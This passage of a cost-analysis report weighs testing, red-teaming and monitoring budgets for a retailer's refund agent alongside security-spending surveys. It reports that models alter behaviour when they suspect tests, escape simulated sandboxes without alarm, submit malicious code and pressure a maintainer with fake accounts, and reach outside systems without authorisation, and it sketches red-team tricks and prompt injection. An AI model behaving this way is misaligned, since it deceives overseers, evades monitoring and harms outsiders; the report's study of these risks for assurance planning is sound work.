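Prepared tests cover failures that somebody has already imagined, while red-teamers look for the others. Red-teamers can combine steps, react to the agent's answers and change their story, as a dishonest customer would. At the retailer, a test might check that the agent refuses a refund over the limit. A red-teamer might split the same refund into six smaller ones, or open a ticket as a customer and then reply to it posing as a supervisor.

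Finds become rarer because the easy faults come first. Suppose the refund agent has ten faults. Five of them take a red-teamer five hours each to find on average, three take 50 hours and two take 500. At $150 an hour, including the time to write up each fault:

| Hours of red-teaming | Faults found in total | Cost of each additional fault |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.9 | about $300 |
| 100 | 8.0 | about $4,400 |
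| 400 | 9.1 | about $39,000 |

The last fault found may still be worth the cost of finding it. If there is a 1% chance that customers would find the fault within a year and that it would cause the $10 million trick scenario, removing it saves an expected $100,000 a year.

The retailer doesn't know how many faults there are, but it can estimate when to stop looking. If it pays several red-teamers to work separately, some will report the same fault. The share of reports that describe a fault nobody else reported is a rough estimate of the chance that the next report will describe a new fault (statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate). If four out of 40 reports describe such faults, the chance is about 10%. The estimate assumes that the next red-teamer works like the earlier ones, so a team with different skills can still find many new faults.

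Finding a flaw also costs more as models improve, because it takes red-teamers longer. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Its red-teamers took minutes to find a universal jailbreak (a general way round a model's safety rules) in one generation of models and several hours in the next, roughly 40 times as long. They still got past the safeguards of every system they tested.

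If the older jailbreak took ten minutes, it cost $25 of a red-teamer's time, and the newer one costs $1,000. The higher cost would discourage someone who wants a free pair of shoes, but not a gang that expects to collect $6 million in a weekend.

### Prices and staff hours

Public prices for testing and red-teaming AI agents are scarce. Evaluators and laboratories more often publish how much work they did, which a budget-holder can convert into a cost estimate. For example, reviewers watched and scored Zhang and Esposito's 2,611 recordings. If each took half an hour at $40 an hour, the reviews took about 1,300 hours and cost about $52,000 over five months. The agent conducted at least 32,000 interviews a week, so the reviewers saw fewer than 0.4% of them.

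Testing advanced models costs more because existing tests become too easy. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates such models, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not put an upper limit on its abilities without developing more hard tasks. Deployers face a milder version of this problem. Once the agent passes every test case, the tests can still reveal a decline but no longer show how good the agent is, so the retailer should budget for writing new cases as well as running old ones.

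Karner and colleagues heard in interviews that some organisations buy testing from outside for an independent opinion or a lower price, not only because they lack the skills. The saving is uncertain, though. Police forces they interviewed said secrecy kept them returning to the same few vetted suppliers, which weakens their bargaining position. The retailer has no such need for secrecy, so it can ask several firms for a price per scored case or per hour and compare these with the cost of its own staff.

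### Monitoring and the time to detection

Monitoring is the easiest of the three to price, because its main benefit is time. Suppose a failure costs $2,000 an hour for as long as it lasts, and has a 20% chance of happening in a given year. Without monitoring the company notices after 30 days, or 720 hours. With monitoring it notices after four hours. The saving is

0.20 × (720 − 4) × $2,000 ≈ $286,000 a year.

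The company has to subtract the cost of monitoring from this saving. Suppose the retailer's alarm checks all 120,000 of its refund requests a year and wrongly flags 2% of them, or 2,400. If a reviewer spends 15 minutes on each false alarm at $40 an hour, the reviews cost $24,000. Software and on-call pay cost another $26,000, which leaves a net saving of about $236,000. If the alarm wrongly flags 20% of requests, the reviews cost $240,000 and the net saving falls to about $20,000. Reviewers may also stop reading carefully after a few months if failures are rare. At a 2% false-alarm rate and one failure every five years, they will dismiss about 12,000 false alarms for each real one.

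Most of the benefit comes from the first, cheapest improvement in speed. Every hour of delay costs $400 a year in expectation, so:

| The company notices after | Expected cost a year |
|---|---|
| 30 days | $288,000 |
| 1 day | $9,600 |
| 4 hours | $1,600 |
| 15 minutes | $100 |

Having a person check the refund totals every morning secures 97% of the saving. The retailer's slow leak costs about $220 an hour, so a daily check is enough. A live alarm is worth paying for when failures are fast, as in the trick scenario, where false refunds cost about $83,000 an hour and a day's delay costs $2 million.

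Monitoring limits losses only if someone acts on its alerts. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to an incident at OpenAI in which the monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but staff took another two and a half hours to stop the run. If a retailer's agent failed in the same way and lost $2,000 an hour, the failure would cost $5,600, of which $5,000 would accrue after the review began. That retailer should spend its next dollar on giving the night shift permission to switch the agent off.

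Holding each action until a person approves it removes the delay but takes reviewers' time. Under Darapaneni and colleagues' formula, people review every action when the expected harm from an action exceeds the cost of reviewing it, but only about a fifth of actions when the harm is about 30% of that cost. For refunds, dividing the cost of a review by the error rate gives a simple threshold that comes close to this. With a $5 review and a 1% error rate, a person should check refunds above $500 before they are issued. At a 5% error rate, the threshold drops to $100.

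Monitoring also needs good records. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that companies should design their logging before launch, because information about failures and usage may be unrecoverable later. For example, a company that finds 50 wrong refunds can't calculate its error rate without knowing how many requests the system handled.

### Why tests of advanced models are losing reliability

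The $1.9 million test assumed that a system behaves the same way in a test as it does in use, and that assumption is getting weaker. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), an AISI study from December, found that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. In 96% of episodes in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

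A model may suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. Anthropic has tried to measure how often suspicion makes a difference by examining the model's internal state during automated audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that suspicion of a test influenced a substantive choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% in three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the changes in behaviour.

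If the model hid its fault in all of those 43% of cases, a test that used to catch 80% of faults would catch 46%, and by the formula its value would fall from $1.9 million to about $1 million. This estimate is pessimistic because some of the choices were probably harmless. It also applies only to faults that a model can hide by behaving better. If the retailer's instructions state the wrong refund period, the agent will get it wrong whether or not it suspects a test.

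A failed test is still good evidence of a problem. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the older Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a problem even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A passed test is now less valuable, and the best replacement for a retailer is evidence from real traffic, such as a random sample of live conversations, which the model cannot tell apart from the rest.

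Monitoring has weakened too. AISI had models try to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that in the least protected version of the test, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alarm, against less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of episodes, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all episodes. AISI tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards off. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that required the most complicated steps, and AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly against behaviour that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out.

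An agent that misreads a refund policy isn't trying to hide anything, so most of the retailer's monitoring is still useful. But the findings are a reason to base alarms on records the agent cannot write to, such as the payment system's totals. Rein similarly argues that companies should protect the tools that record and display what agents do as they protect other critical security systems.

A deployer also cannot simply rely on the developer's assurance. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on safeguards or alignment training. Their review was fairly light and used only Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto it but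 removed nothing. If they are right, the reassurance will not hold as abilities grow, so each new model needs a new assessment. Outsiders may also see little of the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covers a different question, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

### When the tests themselves cause harm

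Testing an agent means letting it act, sometimes with real tools. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it (AISI, 2026). Nobody was harmed. AISI then paused its riskiest cyber tests while it tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reassessed the tests' design. By the start of October it could resume most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The test therefore led to weeks of lost testing and took up the time of several teams.

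Anthropic found four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside companies' systems. All four happened in tests from one outside supplier, which had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. One incident dated from January 2026, and Anthropic found it only in August because its first search had missed some of the transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the wider search that followed. A first scan checked about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and a model reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. People would have needed about 153,000 hours to review the flagged transcripts at a minute each.

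Red-teaming can itself cause losses. At a retailer, for example, a red-teamer's planted comment could trigger real refunds because somebody connected the test agent to the live payment system. If there is a 2% chance of that in a year and it would cost $500,000, the retailer should subtract $10,000 from the value of its testing. Running the tests on a separate copy of the order database would probably cost less.

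### Moving money to where it saves most

The retailer can divide the budget by the same marginal rule that sets its total, giving each additional amount to whichever activity would save the most with it. At the best division, the last dollar spent on each activity saves about the same amount.

Suppose the retailer estimates how much each successive $50,000 would save per year, where each $50,000 also covers the resulting repairs. Each estimate assumes that the retailer has already made the more valuable purchases in the table.

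| Successive $50,000 | Monitoring | Red-teaming | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $667,000 | $333,000 | $133,000 |
| Second | $200,000 | $95,000 | $56,000 |
| Third | $71,000 | $44,000 | $30,000 |
| Fourth | $35,000 | $20,000 | $15,000 |

The organisation buys steps in this order: monitoring, red-teaming, monitoring, testing, red-teaming, monitoring, testing. The last of these saves $56,000. It stops there because the best remaining step would cost $50,000 and save only $44,000. Monitoring gets $150,000, and red-teaming and testing get $100,000 each. The total of $350,000 saves about $1.56 million a year, which matches the Gordon–Loeb curve for that budget.

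The figures are invented, but the largest, $667,000, is easy to check against the loss scenarios. The first $50,000 pays for an alarm on hourly refund totals and somebody with the authority to stop the agent. The trick scenario has an 8% chance of happening each year. Stopping it after four hours instead of 72 would save the retailer about $640,000 a year on average, if claims and lost business shrink along with the false refunds. Catching the slow leak after one month instead of six would save another $80,000 a year. Together these savings come to about $720,000, so the $667,000 estimate allows for an alarm that sometimes fails.

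Many organisations will start by putting most of the money into testing, because engineers already know how to do it. If the retailer spent $200,000 on testing, $100,000 on red-teaming and $50,000 on monitoring, it would save about $1.33 million a year, which is $226,000 less than it would save by dividing the same budget as described above.

The retailer should revise the table as it learns more. If red-teamers keep reporting the same faults, the figure for the next step of red-teaming falls. If the model changes, the figures for testing rise because old results no longer apply. If the retailer decides that its tests catch only half as much as it had assumed, perhaps because the agent behaves better when tested, the second $50,000 of testing is no longer worth spending. Testing then leaves more of the loss for the other activities to remove, which raises the figure for the third step of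 red-teaming from $44,000 to about $56,000, so the $50,000 should move there.

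## What organisations spend now

The retailer now has a budget of about $350,000 and a way of dividing it. A finance director will probably ask what other companies spend. Yearly surveys try to answer this for security, but only a few partial figures exist for AI assurance, and AI developers publish little about what their safety work costs.

### Security budgets

IANS, which advises security executives, and Artico Search, which recruits them, have surveyed chief information security officers (CISOs) every year since 2020. Their *2025 Security Budget Summary Report* (2025) covers 587 CISOs, who answered between April and August 2025 and reported their own figures. Security took an average of 8.6% of IT spending in 2020, 11.9% in 2024 and 10.9% in 2025. Its share of revenue rose from 0.50% in 2020 to 0.69% in 2024 and stayed there in 2025. Of the CISOs surveyed in 2025, 88% were in the United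 States, and 42% worked in finance or technology.

The fall in 2025 came about because IT spending grew faster than security budgets, which still grew by an average of 4%, down from 8% the year before. IANS and Artico Search attribute the faster growth in IT spending to AI and cloud computing. A company that matched both averages would have raised its IT spending by about 14%.

The 2026 edition came out in September and covers more than 500 security executives. Hinton (2026) reports in *AI Security Spending Takes Priority. Most Budgets Stay Flat Or Shrink* that the average budget grew by 5% but the median did not grow. Budgets were flat at 45% of organisations and fell at 10%. Venture-backed companies averaged 14% growth, while government bodies and non-profits averaged 1%.

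Only about 35 of the 587 CISOs in the 2025 sample worked in retail or hospitality, so the retailer's closest peers are in a different survey. RH-ISAC's *CISO Benchmark Report Finds AI Driving New Era of Cybersecurity Risk* describes a 2026 survey of more than 200 CISOs in those industries. RH-ISAC, an association through which retailers and hotels share information about threats, ran it with IANS. Security spending was 0.75% of revenue in 2025, up from 0.57% a year earlier, and IT spending was 3.9%, up from 3.2%. Help Net Security's *CISOs grapple with AI demands within flat budgets* adds that security took 5.8% of IT spending. The rise from 0.57% to 0.75% is almost a third in one year, which does not fit easily with Help Net Security's account of budgets that grow in small steps. The mix of companies that answered had probably changed.

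*Cybersecurity Budgets Are Growing Fast. AI Threats Are Growing Faster* (2026), by the consultancy BCG, reports that spending grew by 12% in 2025, more than the expected 7%. That is three times the 4% that IANS and Artico Search found for the same year. BCG surveyed 302 security leaders in March 2026 with GLG, a firm that connects clients with experts.

### Why the ratios differ

Suppose the retailer, which sells $500 million of goods a year, spends the retail average of 3.9% of revenue on IT, or $19.5 million. It could then use any of four averages to work out a "normal" security budget:

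| Average | Implied security budget |
|---|---|
| 0.75% of revenue (RH-ISAC) | $3.75 million |
| 0.69% of revenue (IANS and Artico Search) | $3.45 million |
| 10.9% of IT spending (IANS and Artico Search) | $2.13 million |
| 5.8% of IT spending (RH-ISAC) | $1.13 million |

The highest figure is more than three times the lowest, and both come from the survey of the retailer's own industry.

That survey's averages seem inconsistent. If security is 0.75% of revenue and IT is 3.9%, security should be about 19% of IT, not 5.8%. An unusual mix of companies could produce this result, because an average of ratios can differ from the ratio of the averages. If nine of ten retailers spend 2% of revenue on IT and 3% of their IT budget on security, while the tenth sells only online and spends 21% of revenue on IT and 31% of that on security, the average IT share is 3.9% of revenue and the average security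 share is 5.8% of IT. Security then averages 0.7% of revenue, close to the published 0.75%. But this example depends on one very unusual company. More likely, different CISOs answered different questions, since IANS lets people skip questions in its own yearly survey.

Security spending as a share of revenue also varies with company size. *AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending* (Jones, 2026) reports 2026 budgets ranging from about $1 million a year at companies with revenue of $100 million or less to more than $30 million at companies with revenue above $10 billion. The small companies spend at least 1% of revenue, while $30 million is 0.3% of $10 billion. Some security costs are fixed, so a survey with more small companies will report a higher share of revenue.

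The meaning of "security budget" also changes over time. Steve Martano of Artico Search recalls that five years ago most CISOs did not run their company's identity programme, which controls who can log in to what, but now nearly all of them do. Suppose a company spends $20 million on IT, including $1.7 million on security and $400,000 on identity management. If it moves identity management under the CISO, the security share rises from 8.5% to 10.5%, although total spending has not changed. This may explain some of the rise between 2020 and 2024.

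Security budgets depend on a company's finances at least as much as on its risks. *AI the Top Priority for New Spend as Cyber Budgets Flatline* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes the 2026 IANS report's finding that ownership and financial performance matter most for budget growth. Hinton reports that 48% of CISOs with growing budgets gave increased business or operational risk as a reason, and only 3% pointed to a major breach in their industry. Of those with shrinking budgets, 78% blamed company-wide cost-cutting. In *IANS Research and Artico Search Release Security Budget Benchmark Report* (Hildreth, 2025), Nick Kakolowski, who directs research at IANS, said of security that "its budget is largely a reflection of the macro environment and organizational goals". A company that matches the average budget is therefore basing its spending partly on other companies' finances.

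### Who asks and who answers

Survey results differ even on whether budgets are growing. In the 2026 IANS survey, 45% of CISOs had a larger budget than the year before. *AI drives cyber budgets yet remains first on the chop list* (Tarre, 2026) reports on a survey of 750 IT decision-makers, commissioned by the security software company Exabeam, in which 95% planned to raise their 2026 security budgets and 74% expected double-digit growth. Part of the gap is the difference between plans and results, since 64% of the CISOs in the IANS survey also expect an increase for 2027. But optimism probably doesn't explain all of it.

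Security vendors benefit from reports of high spending, because customers who think their rivals are spending more are easier to sell to. *Companies are spending more on AI governance and getting less control* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a report by DNSFilter, a company that filters internet traffic. In its survey, 74.5% of respondents had larger security budgets than a year earlier, and 40.3% would put their next security dollar into AI security and governance. DNSFilter's chief executive then argued in *The Two Most Expensive Habits in Security Spending* (Carnesi, 2026) that the next wave of AI security money will go to finding out which AI tools a company already uses. DNSFilter can detect those tools from its own traffic data.

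The traffic data provide a rare check on survey answers. Only 0.5% of respondents said that their employees used more than ten AI tools for work. On the networks that DNSFilter serves, 15.2% of organisations connected to more than ten AI vendors over two business days in August 2026, about 30 times the share. The two groups differ, and connecting to a vendor does not necessarily mean using its tools for work. Still, if IT staff are this wrong about how many AI tools their company uses, there is little reason to trust their estimate of what it spends on checking those tools.

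IANS and Artico Search have a milder interest in the results. They state that no third party pays for the survey or influences it, but their customers are security executives, and they recommend using the results to argue for more money. Respondents also stand to gain from larger budgets. Only 11% of the CISOs in the 2025 survey called their teams adequately staffed, which may be accurate, but few department heads would say they had enough staff.

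### Spending on AI assurance

The most direct figure on AI assurance spending comes from a survey for Kroll, a risk advisory firm. In November and December 2025, Sapio Research surveyed 1,000 cybersecurity decision-makers at companies with revenue of at least $50 million. On average, their organisations spent 13% of their AI project budgets on "using AI to test security controls or to test the models themselves".

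Testing AI models is AI assurance, but using AI to test security controls is a different activity. It might mean pointing an AI tool at the company's firewall, which makes the firewall safer but doesn't show whether a refund agent keeps to the refund policy. Kroll doesn't report how the spending splits between the two. The figure also leaves out monitoring, which is the largest item in the retailer's own division of its spending, and repairs, without which testing has no value.

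Suppose the retailer spends $2 million a year on AI projects. Thirteen per cent of that is $260,000. If all of it went on testing models, the retailer would be spending more than the $200,000 it calculated for testing and red-teaming together. If only a quarter did, it would be spending $65,000, about a third of the calculated amount. Kroll's average is consistent with either case.

Kroll treats the 13% as too low, without explaining how it knows the right level. It reports that 89% of organisations with very low security maturity had an AI-related incident in the past two years, against 54% of those with very high maturity. This is a raw comparison, like the ones between Israeli firms and between US hospitals, though its result is in the opposite direction. Kroll also sells advice on AI risk and governance.

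The 2026 IANS survey lists AI as a separate line at 3% of the average security budget, or about $112,000 for a retailer with a security budget of $3.75 million. *AI tops cybersecurity spending as CISOs boost budgets* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes this line as security tooling, so it excludes the staff who read conversations and write test cases. Hinton warns finance directors that an AI line may also combine AI that defends the company with protection for the company's own use of AI. Much of the new money is clearly for defence. When 69% of CISOs named AI among their priorities for extra funding, the specific uses that Jones lists were automating security operations and managing identities. Holmes reports in *AI Threats Are Reshaping Where Companies Spend Their Cybersecurity Budgets* that large companies have also raised planned spending on systems that monitor how their employees use AI. Such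 a system would detect an employee pasting customer data into a chatbot, but not the company's own chatbot promising a customer the wrong fare.

Most companies could not look up what they spend on AI assurance. In the IANS survey, only 24% of organisations track AI separately within the security budget. Another 38% mix it in with other security spending, and the remaining 38% pay for it from IT, data or innovation budgets, where the CISO may not see it. When a product team tests its own agent, the cost may appear only in the engineers' salaries. About 70% of organisations that track AI separately reported increased AI funding, compared with 42% of those that mix it in and 31% of those where another department pays. A separate budget line may help managers win funding, or companies may create one because they are already spending more. It may also just make an increase easier to see.

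More surveys cover AI governance than AI spending, and their results are harder to compare. BCG found that 41% of respondents had formal AI governance. Kroll found that 48% had little or no governance over which AI tools and services staff adopt. *UK firms sharpen AI governance focus* (Kelly, 2026) reports a KPMG survey of senior business leaders in which 64% of UK firms gave responsibility for AI decisions to a top executive or someone above that level, compared with 54% elsewhere. *Head of AI Security Roles Surge in Large Organizations* (Coker, 2026) reports another IANS finding, that 65% of large organisations have a head of AI security, although accountability for AI governance remains unsettled. A company can write a policy or appoint an executive for very little money, so we can infer little about assurance budgets from these figures. At best they show whether anybody has the authority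 to act on a test result.

BCG's figures on specific controls are more relevant. Only 23% of respondents monitored or logged their AI agents, and fewer than 20% had tools to detect prompt injection. But just 70 of the 302 people surveyed answered this question, so the 23% could easily be anything from 13% to 33%. BCG also compared companies that had seven or more AI controls with companies that had three or fewer. Depending on the threat, 18% to 29% of the first group reported significant harm, against 30% to 46% of the second. The first group had 18 companies and the second had 26, so one different answer would move the first group's percentage by almost six points.

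Official figures for AI assurance, such as the UK government's estimate of £1 billion for the UK market, count what suppliers earn rather than what companies spend. They miss the in-house testing that Karner and colleagues described, and they can include sales to customers abroad. A growing market could mean that companies are doing more assurance or only that they are buying in work their own staff used to do.

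### What AI developers spend on safety

A developer's share prospectus is the obvious place to look for its spending, because it has to describe the company's finances to investors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in the United States on October 26, opens with the company's purpose. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has to balance its shareholders' financial interests against the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI". The cover gives no figure for spending on that purpose.

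*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) draws ten main points from a close reading of the filing, none of which is a figure for safety spending. Anthropic has $131 billion on hand and has committed to about $800 billion of computing. In Mowshowitz's reading, the company plays down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to bear real costs for safety. One per cent of the computing commitments would be about $8 billion, so even a small difference in the share that goes to safety would be a large sum.

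A single figure for safety spending would be hard to define in any case. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is safety work, but it also makes the model easier to sell to a bank. Postponing a release to finish the tests costs money, but accountants wouldn't record the lost sales as safety spending. A company could count the training as safety spending to look responsible, or leave out both to look efficient.

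Some people have therefore counted publications instead. Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* covers 59 blog posts by OpenAI, 86 by Anthropic and 233 papers by Google DeepMind. Finke used a language model to estimate from each title how likely the work was to be about safety, then estimated how the safety share had changed over time. The estimated share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell at Anthropic. The uncertainty ranges for the three companies overlapped or nearly did.

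Finke doubts that this measures what matters, and commenters on the post gave specific reasons. Anthropic publishes many of its safety posts on a separate site that the count missed. DeepMind does a lot of scientific work unrelated to its main language models, which lowers its safety share. Most importantly, laboratories rarely publish research that would help a rival build a better model, but have little reason to hide most safety work. Suppose a laboratory has 50 safety researchers and 1,000 others, and each produces one result a year. If it publishes every safety result but only one in twenty of the others, it will publish 50 of each. Half of its publications will be about safety, although less than 5% of its researchers work on it.

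The bias can also shift from year to year. If the laboratory becomes more secretive and publishes only one in forty of its other results, the safety share rises to two-thirds even if its work doesn't change. If it starts announcing more products on the same page, the safety share falls. Finke suspects that something like the second case may have happened at Anthropic.

Shares of staff or computing would be better measures of resources, but staff counts leave out the work that models now do, such as reviewing Anthropic's flagged transcripts, and a share of computing would leave out the people who read the results and decide whether to delay a release.

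### What a benchmark can tell a budget-holder

Even an accurate average would not be enough for the retailer to judge its budget. Suppose two companies each have sales of $500 million and an IT budget of $20 million, and both spend 1% of IT, or $200,000, on AI assurance because a survey gave that as the norm. The first is the retailer, whose agent can change business customers' orders and whose expected loss is $2 million a year. The second has an agent that answers product questions and can issue small vouchers, and the company's expected loss is $200,000 a year. Spending works equally well at both, and the first $100,000 halves the probability of failure.

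| | The retailer | The company with the voucher agent |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss with no spending | $2,000,000 | $200,000 |
| Best spending | $347,000 | $41,000 |
| Spending plus remaining loss, at the best level | $794,000 | $183,000 |
| Spending plus remaining loss, at $200,000 | $867,000 | $267,000 |

Both companies spend the same share of their IT budgets on assurance, but the retailer spends too little and is $72,000 a year worse off than it could be, while the other company spends nearly five times what it should. Following the norm costs the second company $267,000 in total, so it would do better to spend nothing and accept the expected loss of $200,000.

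Under a fixed ratio, assurance spending also changes even when the risk stays the same. If the retailer spends an extra $10 million on new warehouse software, following the 1% norm would add $100,000 to its budget for checking its refund agent. If the price of AI models halves, following a norm based on AI budgets would reduce testing, though a cheaper agent with the same powers can do the same damage.

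Copying makes averages even less informative. IANS and Artico Search advise CISOs to look up their peers' budget trends before they ask for money. This is sensible for someone who has to persuade a board, but the more companies do it, the more next year's average will repeat this year's. Companies also can't tell from an average whether the whole industry spends too little.

A benchmark is useful for finding an outlier and making somebody explain it. At $350,000, the retailer would spend 9% of a $3.75 million security budget on AI assurance, three times the 3% that goes to AI tools in the average company. Part of the difference is that the retailer's figure includes staff, repairs and restrictions on the agent. For the rest, the retailer can turn the Gordon–Loeb formula round and ask what expected loss would make the average budget the right one:

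vL = (αz + 1)²/α

With z at $112,500 and α at 1 per $100,000, the implied expected loss is about $450,000 a year. The retailer's own estimate, a 20% chance of losing $10 million, is more than four times that, so the retailer has to explain why its agent is so much riskier. It may have a good reason, for example that most companies don't let an agent rewrite customers' orders. If not, the first thing to recheck is the failure probability or the size of the loss.

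Comparing budgets with peers can also reveal unusually low spending. A company whose agent makes payments and whose assurance budget is a tenth of its peers' may have found a cheaper way to be safe, such as a strict payment limit. Or its engineers' time may be in another department's budget, or nobody may have asked for the money. To make this comparison properly, a company needs to know how widely its peers' budgets vary as well as their average, and the peers' AI systems should have similar authority to its own. The security surveys sort companies by revenue, industry and ownership, but a retailer with a refund agent would learn more about AI assurance from five companies with similar agents than from 500 companies of its own size.

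## Why organisations may spend too little

A company that copies its peers also copies their mistakes, and there is reason to think many of them spend too little. The retailer might spend less than is good for itself, for example $200,000 a year when its own losses justify $347,000. Or it might spend the full $347,000 and still do less than would be best for everyone its agent can hurt. Better estimates can correct the first problem, but not the second if the company leaves harm to others out of its calculations.

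### Harm that falls on outsiders

Economists call a cost that falls on people other than the decision-maker an externality. Moore gives the example of Equifax, a US credit bureau that lost the credit reports of 143 million people in 2017. The breach may have harmed banks through extra fraud, and it harmed the US government because the reports covered employees with security clearances. Only Equifax could have prevented the breach, but it did not pay for all of the harm.

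The retailer's agent can do similar damage. If it cancels a café's order before a holiday weekend, the café may claim compensation, but the waiters who lose their shifts will not. The retailer's estimate of $10 million per serious failure includes the claims it expects to pay but leaves out harm that does not lead to a claim.

Gordon, Loeb, Lucyshyn and Zhou (2015) extended the Gordon–Loeb model to cover such harm. The calculation stays the same, but the loss now has two parts, the company's own (L_P) and the outsiders' (L_E). For the retailer's formula, the best spending for society is

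z = (√(αv(L_P + L_E)) − 1)/α.

Suppose a serious failure costs outsiders $20 million. With a 20% chance of failure each year, including that cost adds $4 million to the retailer's own expected loss of $2 million. The term under the square root rises from 20 to 60, and the best amount to spend rises from about $347,000 to $675,000.

| Each year | Retailer spends $347,000 | Retailer spends $675,000 |
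|---|---|---|
| Failure probability | 4.5% | 2.6% |
| Retailer's spending plus its own expected loss | $794,000 | $933,000 |
| Outsiders' expected loss | $894,000 | $516,000 |
| Total | $1,689,000 | $1,449,000 |

The higher budget saves outsiders $378,000 a year and costs the retailer $138,000. Society gains overall, but a finance director who considered only the company's own figures would have no reason to approve the change.

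The 2015 paper's best-known conclusion is that counting outsiders' losses raises the best level of spending by at most 37% of those expected losses. In this example, that limit is about $1.47 million, but the best level rises by only $327,000, or 8% of outsiders' expected loss. The 37% figure is therefore a poor guide to how much more a company should spend. It is more useful for describing the ceiling on spending, which rises from $736,000 to about $2.2 million when the expected loss grows from $2 million to $6 million.

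The limit can fail when applied to the increase in spending itself. Take a retailer that needs $2 million of spending to halve its risk. Counting only its own losses, it should spend nothing. If outsiders also stand to lose $2 million a year, the formula gives $828,000, which is 41% of their loss. Harm to outsiders matters a great deal to the decision when, as here, the company has little reason of its own to spend.

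The law determines how much of the harm falls on others rather than on the organisation. Moore retells Ross Anderson's comparison of American and British banks in the 1990s. American banks had to refund customers who disputed a card payment, so they had a strong reason to invest in preventing fraud. British banks could often argue that the customer had been careless with the PIN, and Britain had more fraud per head. The two countries differ in other ways, so the comparison can't prove that the refund rule caused the gap, but the mechanism is plausible. If Air Canada had persuaded the tribunal that it was not liable for its chatbot's advice, the airline would have lost only some goodwill when the advice was wrong, and would have had less reason to test for errors.

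### Protection that depends on other companies

The retailer's return on assurance can also fall because of what other companies do. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) models this for airlines deciding whether to screen bags for bombs. An airline that screens removes the danger from the bags it checks in, but it has no time to inspect bags transferred from other airlines. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 in 1988 began its journey in Malta and changed planes at Frankfurt and London, where nobody inspected the bag.

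In their example there are two identical airlines. Without screening, an airline has a 20% chance of a bomb on its own plane from its own bags, and a 10% chance of passing one to the other airline. A bomb costs 1,000 and screening costs 185. An airline's expected cost then depends on what the other one does:

| | The other airline screens | The other airline does not |
|---|---|---|
| This airline screens | 185 | 285 |
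| This airline does not | 200 | 280 |

If the other airline screens, screening costs less than not screening (185 against 200). If the other airline does not screen, screening costs slightly more (285 against 280), because it removes only part of the danger. Each airline therefore does whatever it expects the other to do. If each expects the other not to screen, each pays 280, when it would have paid 185 if both had screened.

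The price of screening determines how hard it is to stop both airlines going without it. Below 180, each airline screens whatever the other does. Between 180 and 200, both may go without screening, but a small, temporary subsidy can get both to screen. At a price of 185, a subsidy of slightly more than 5 persuades one airline to screen. The other then finds screening worthwhile without a subsidy, and the first keeps screening after its subsidy ends. Kunreuther and Heal call this tipping. Between 200 and 280, neither airline will screen by choice, although both would be better off if both did. A temporary subsidy would not solve this, so the airlines need a binding agreement or a rule.

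Companies whose AI agents deal with one another are in much the same position. The retailer can test its own agent thoroughly, but if a wholesaler's agent follows instructions hidden in a web page, it may pass them to the retailer's agent as an ordinary change to an order. The number of partners matters more here than it does for airlines. In the airline model, a bag can only go to one place, so extra airlines slightly reduce the danger that each one faces from the others. A computer virus, however, can spread to every member of a network, and Kunreuther and Heal conclude that each member's incentive to protect itself approaches zero as the number of unprotected members grows. If each unprotected partner independently has a 10% chance of infecting the retailer, protection worth 200 to an isolated company is worth about 70 with ten such partners and about 8 with thirty.

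El Al was the only airline that screened transferred bags, and the retailer can take a similar approach with its partners. The retailer's own testing keeps most of its value if its agent treats every message from a partner as unverified and a person confirms any large change that a partner's agent requests.

### Who does the work when several companies share a system

In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian distinguishes three ways that people's efforts can combine to make a system reliable. Each has a plausible counterpart among companies that build and use AI.

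- **Total effort.** Reliability depends on the sum of everyone's work. A model's developer and the retailer both look for faults in the same agent, and a fault is gone whichever of them catches it.
- **Weakest link.** Reliability depends on whoever does least. An order passes through the agents of a retailer, a wholesaler and a courier, and an attacker gets in through the most careless one.
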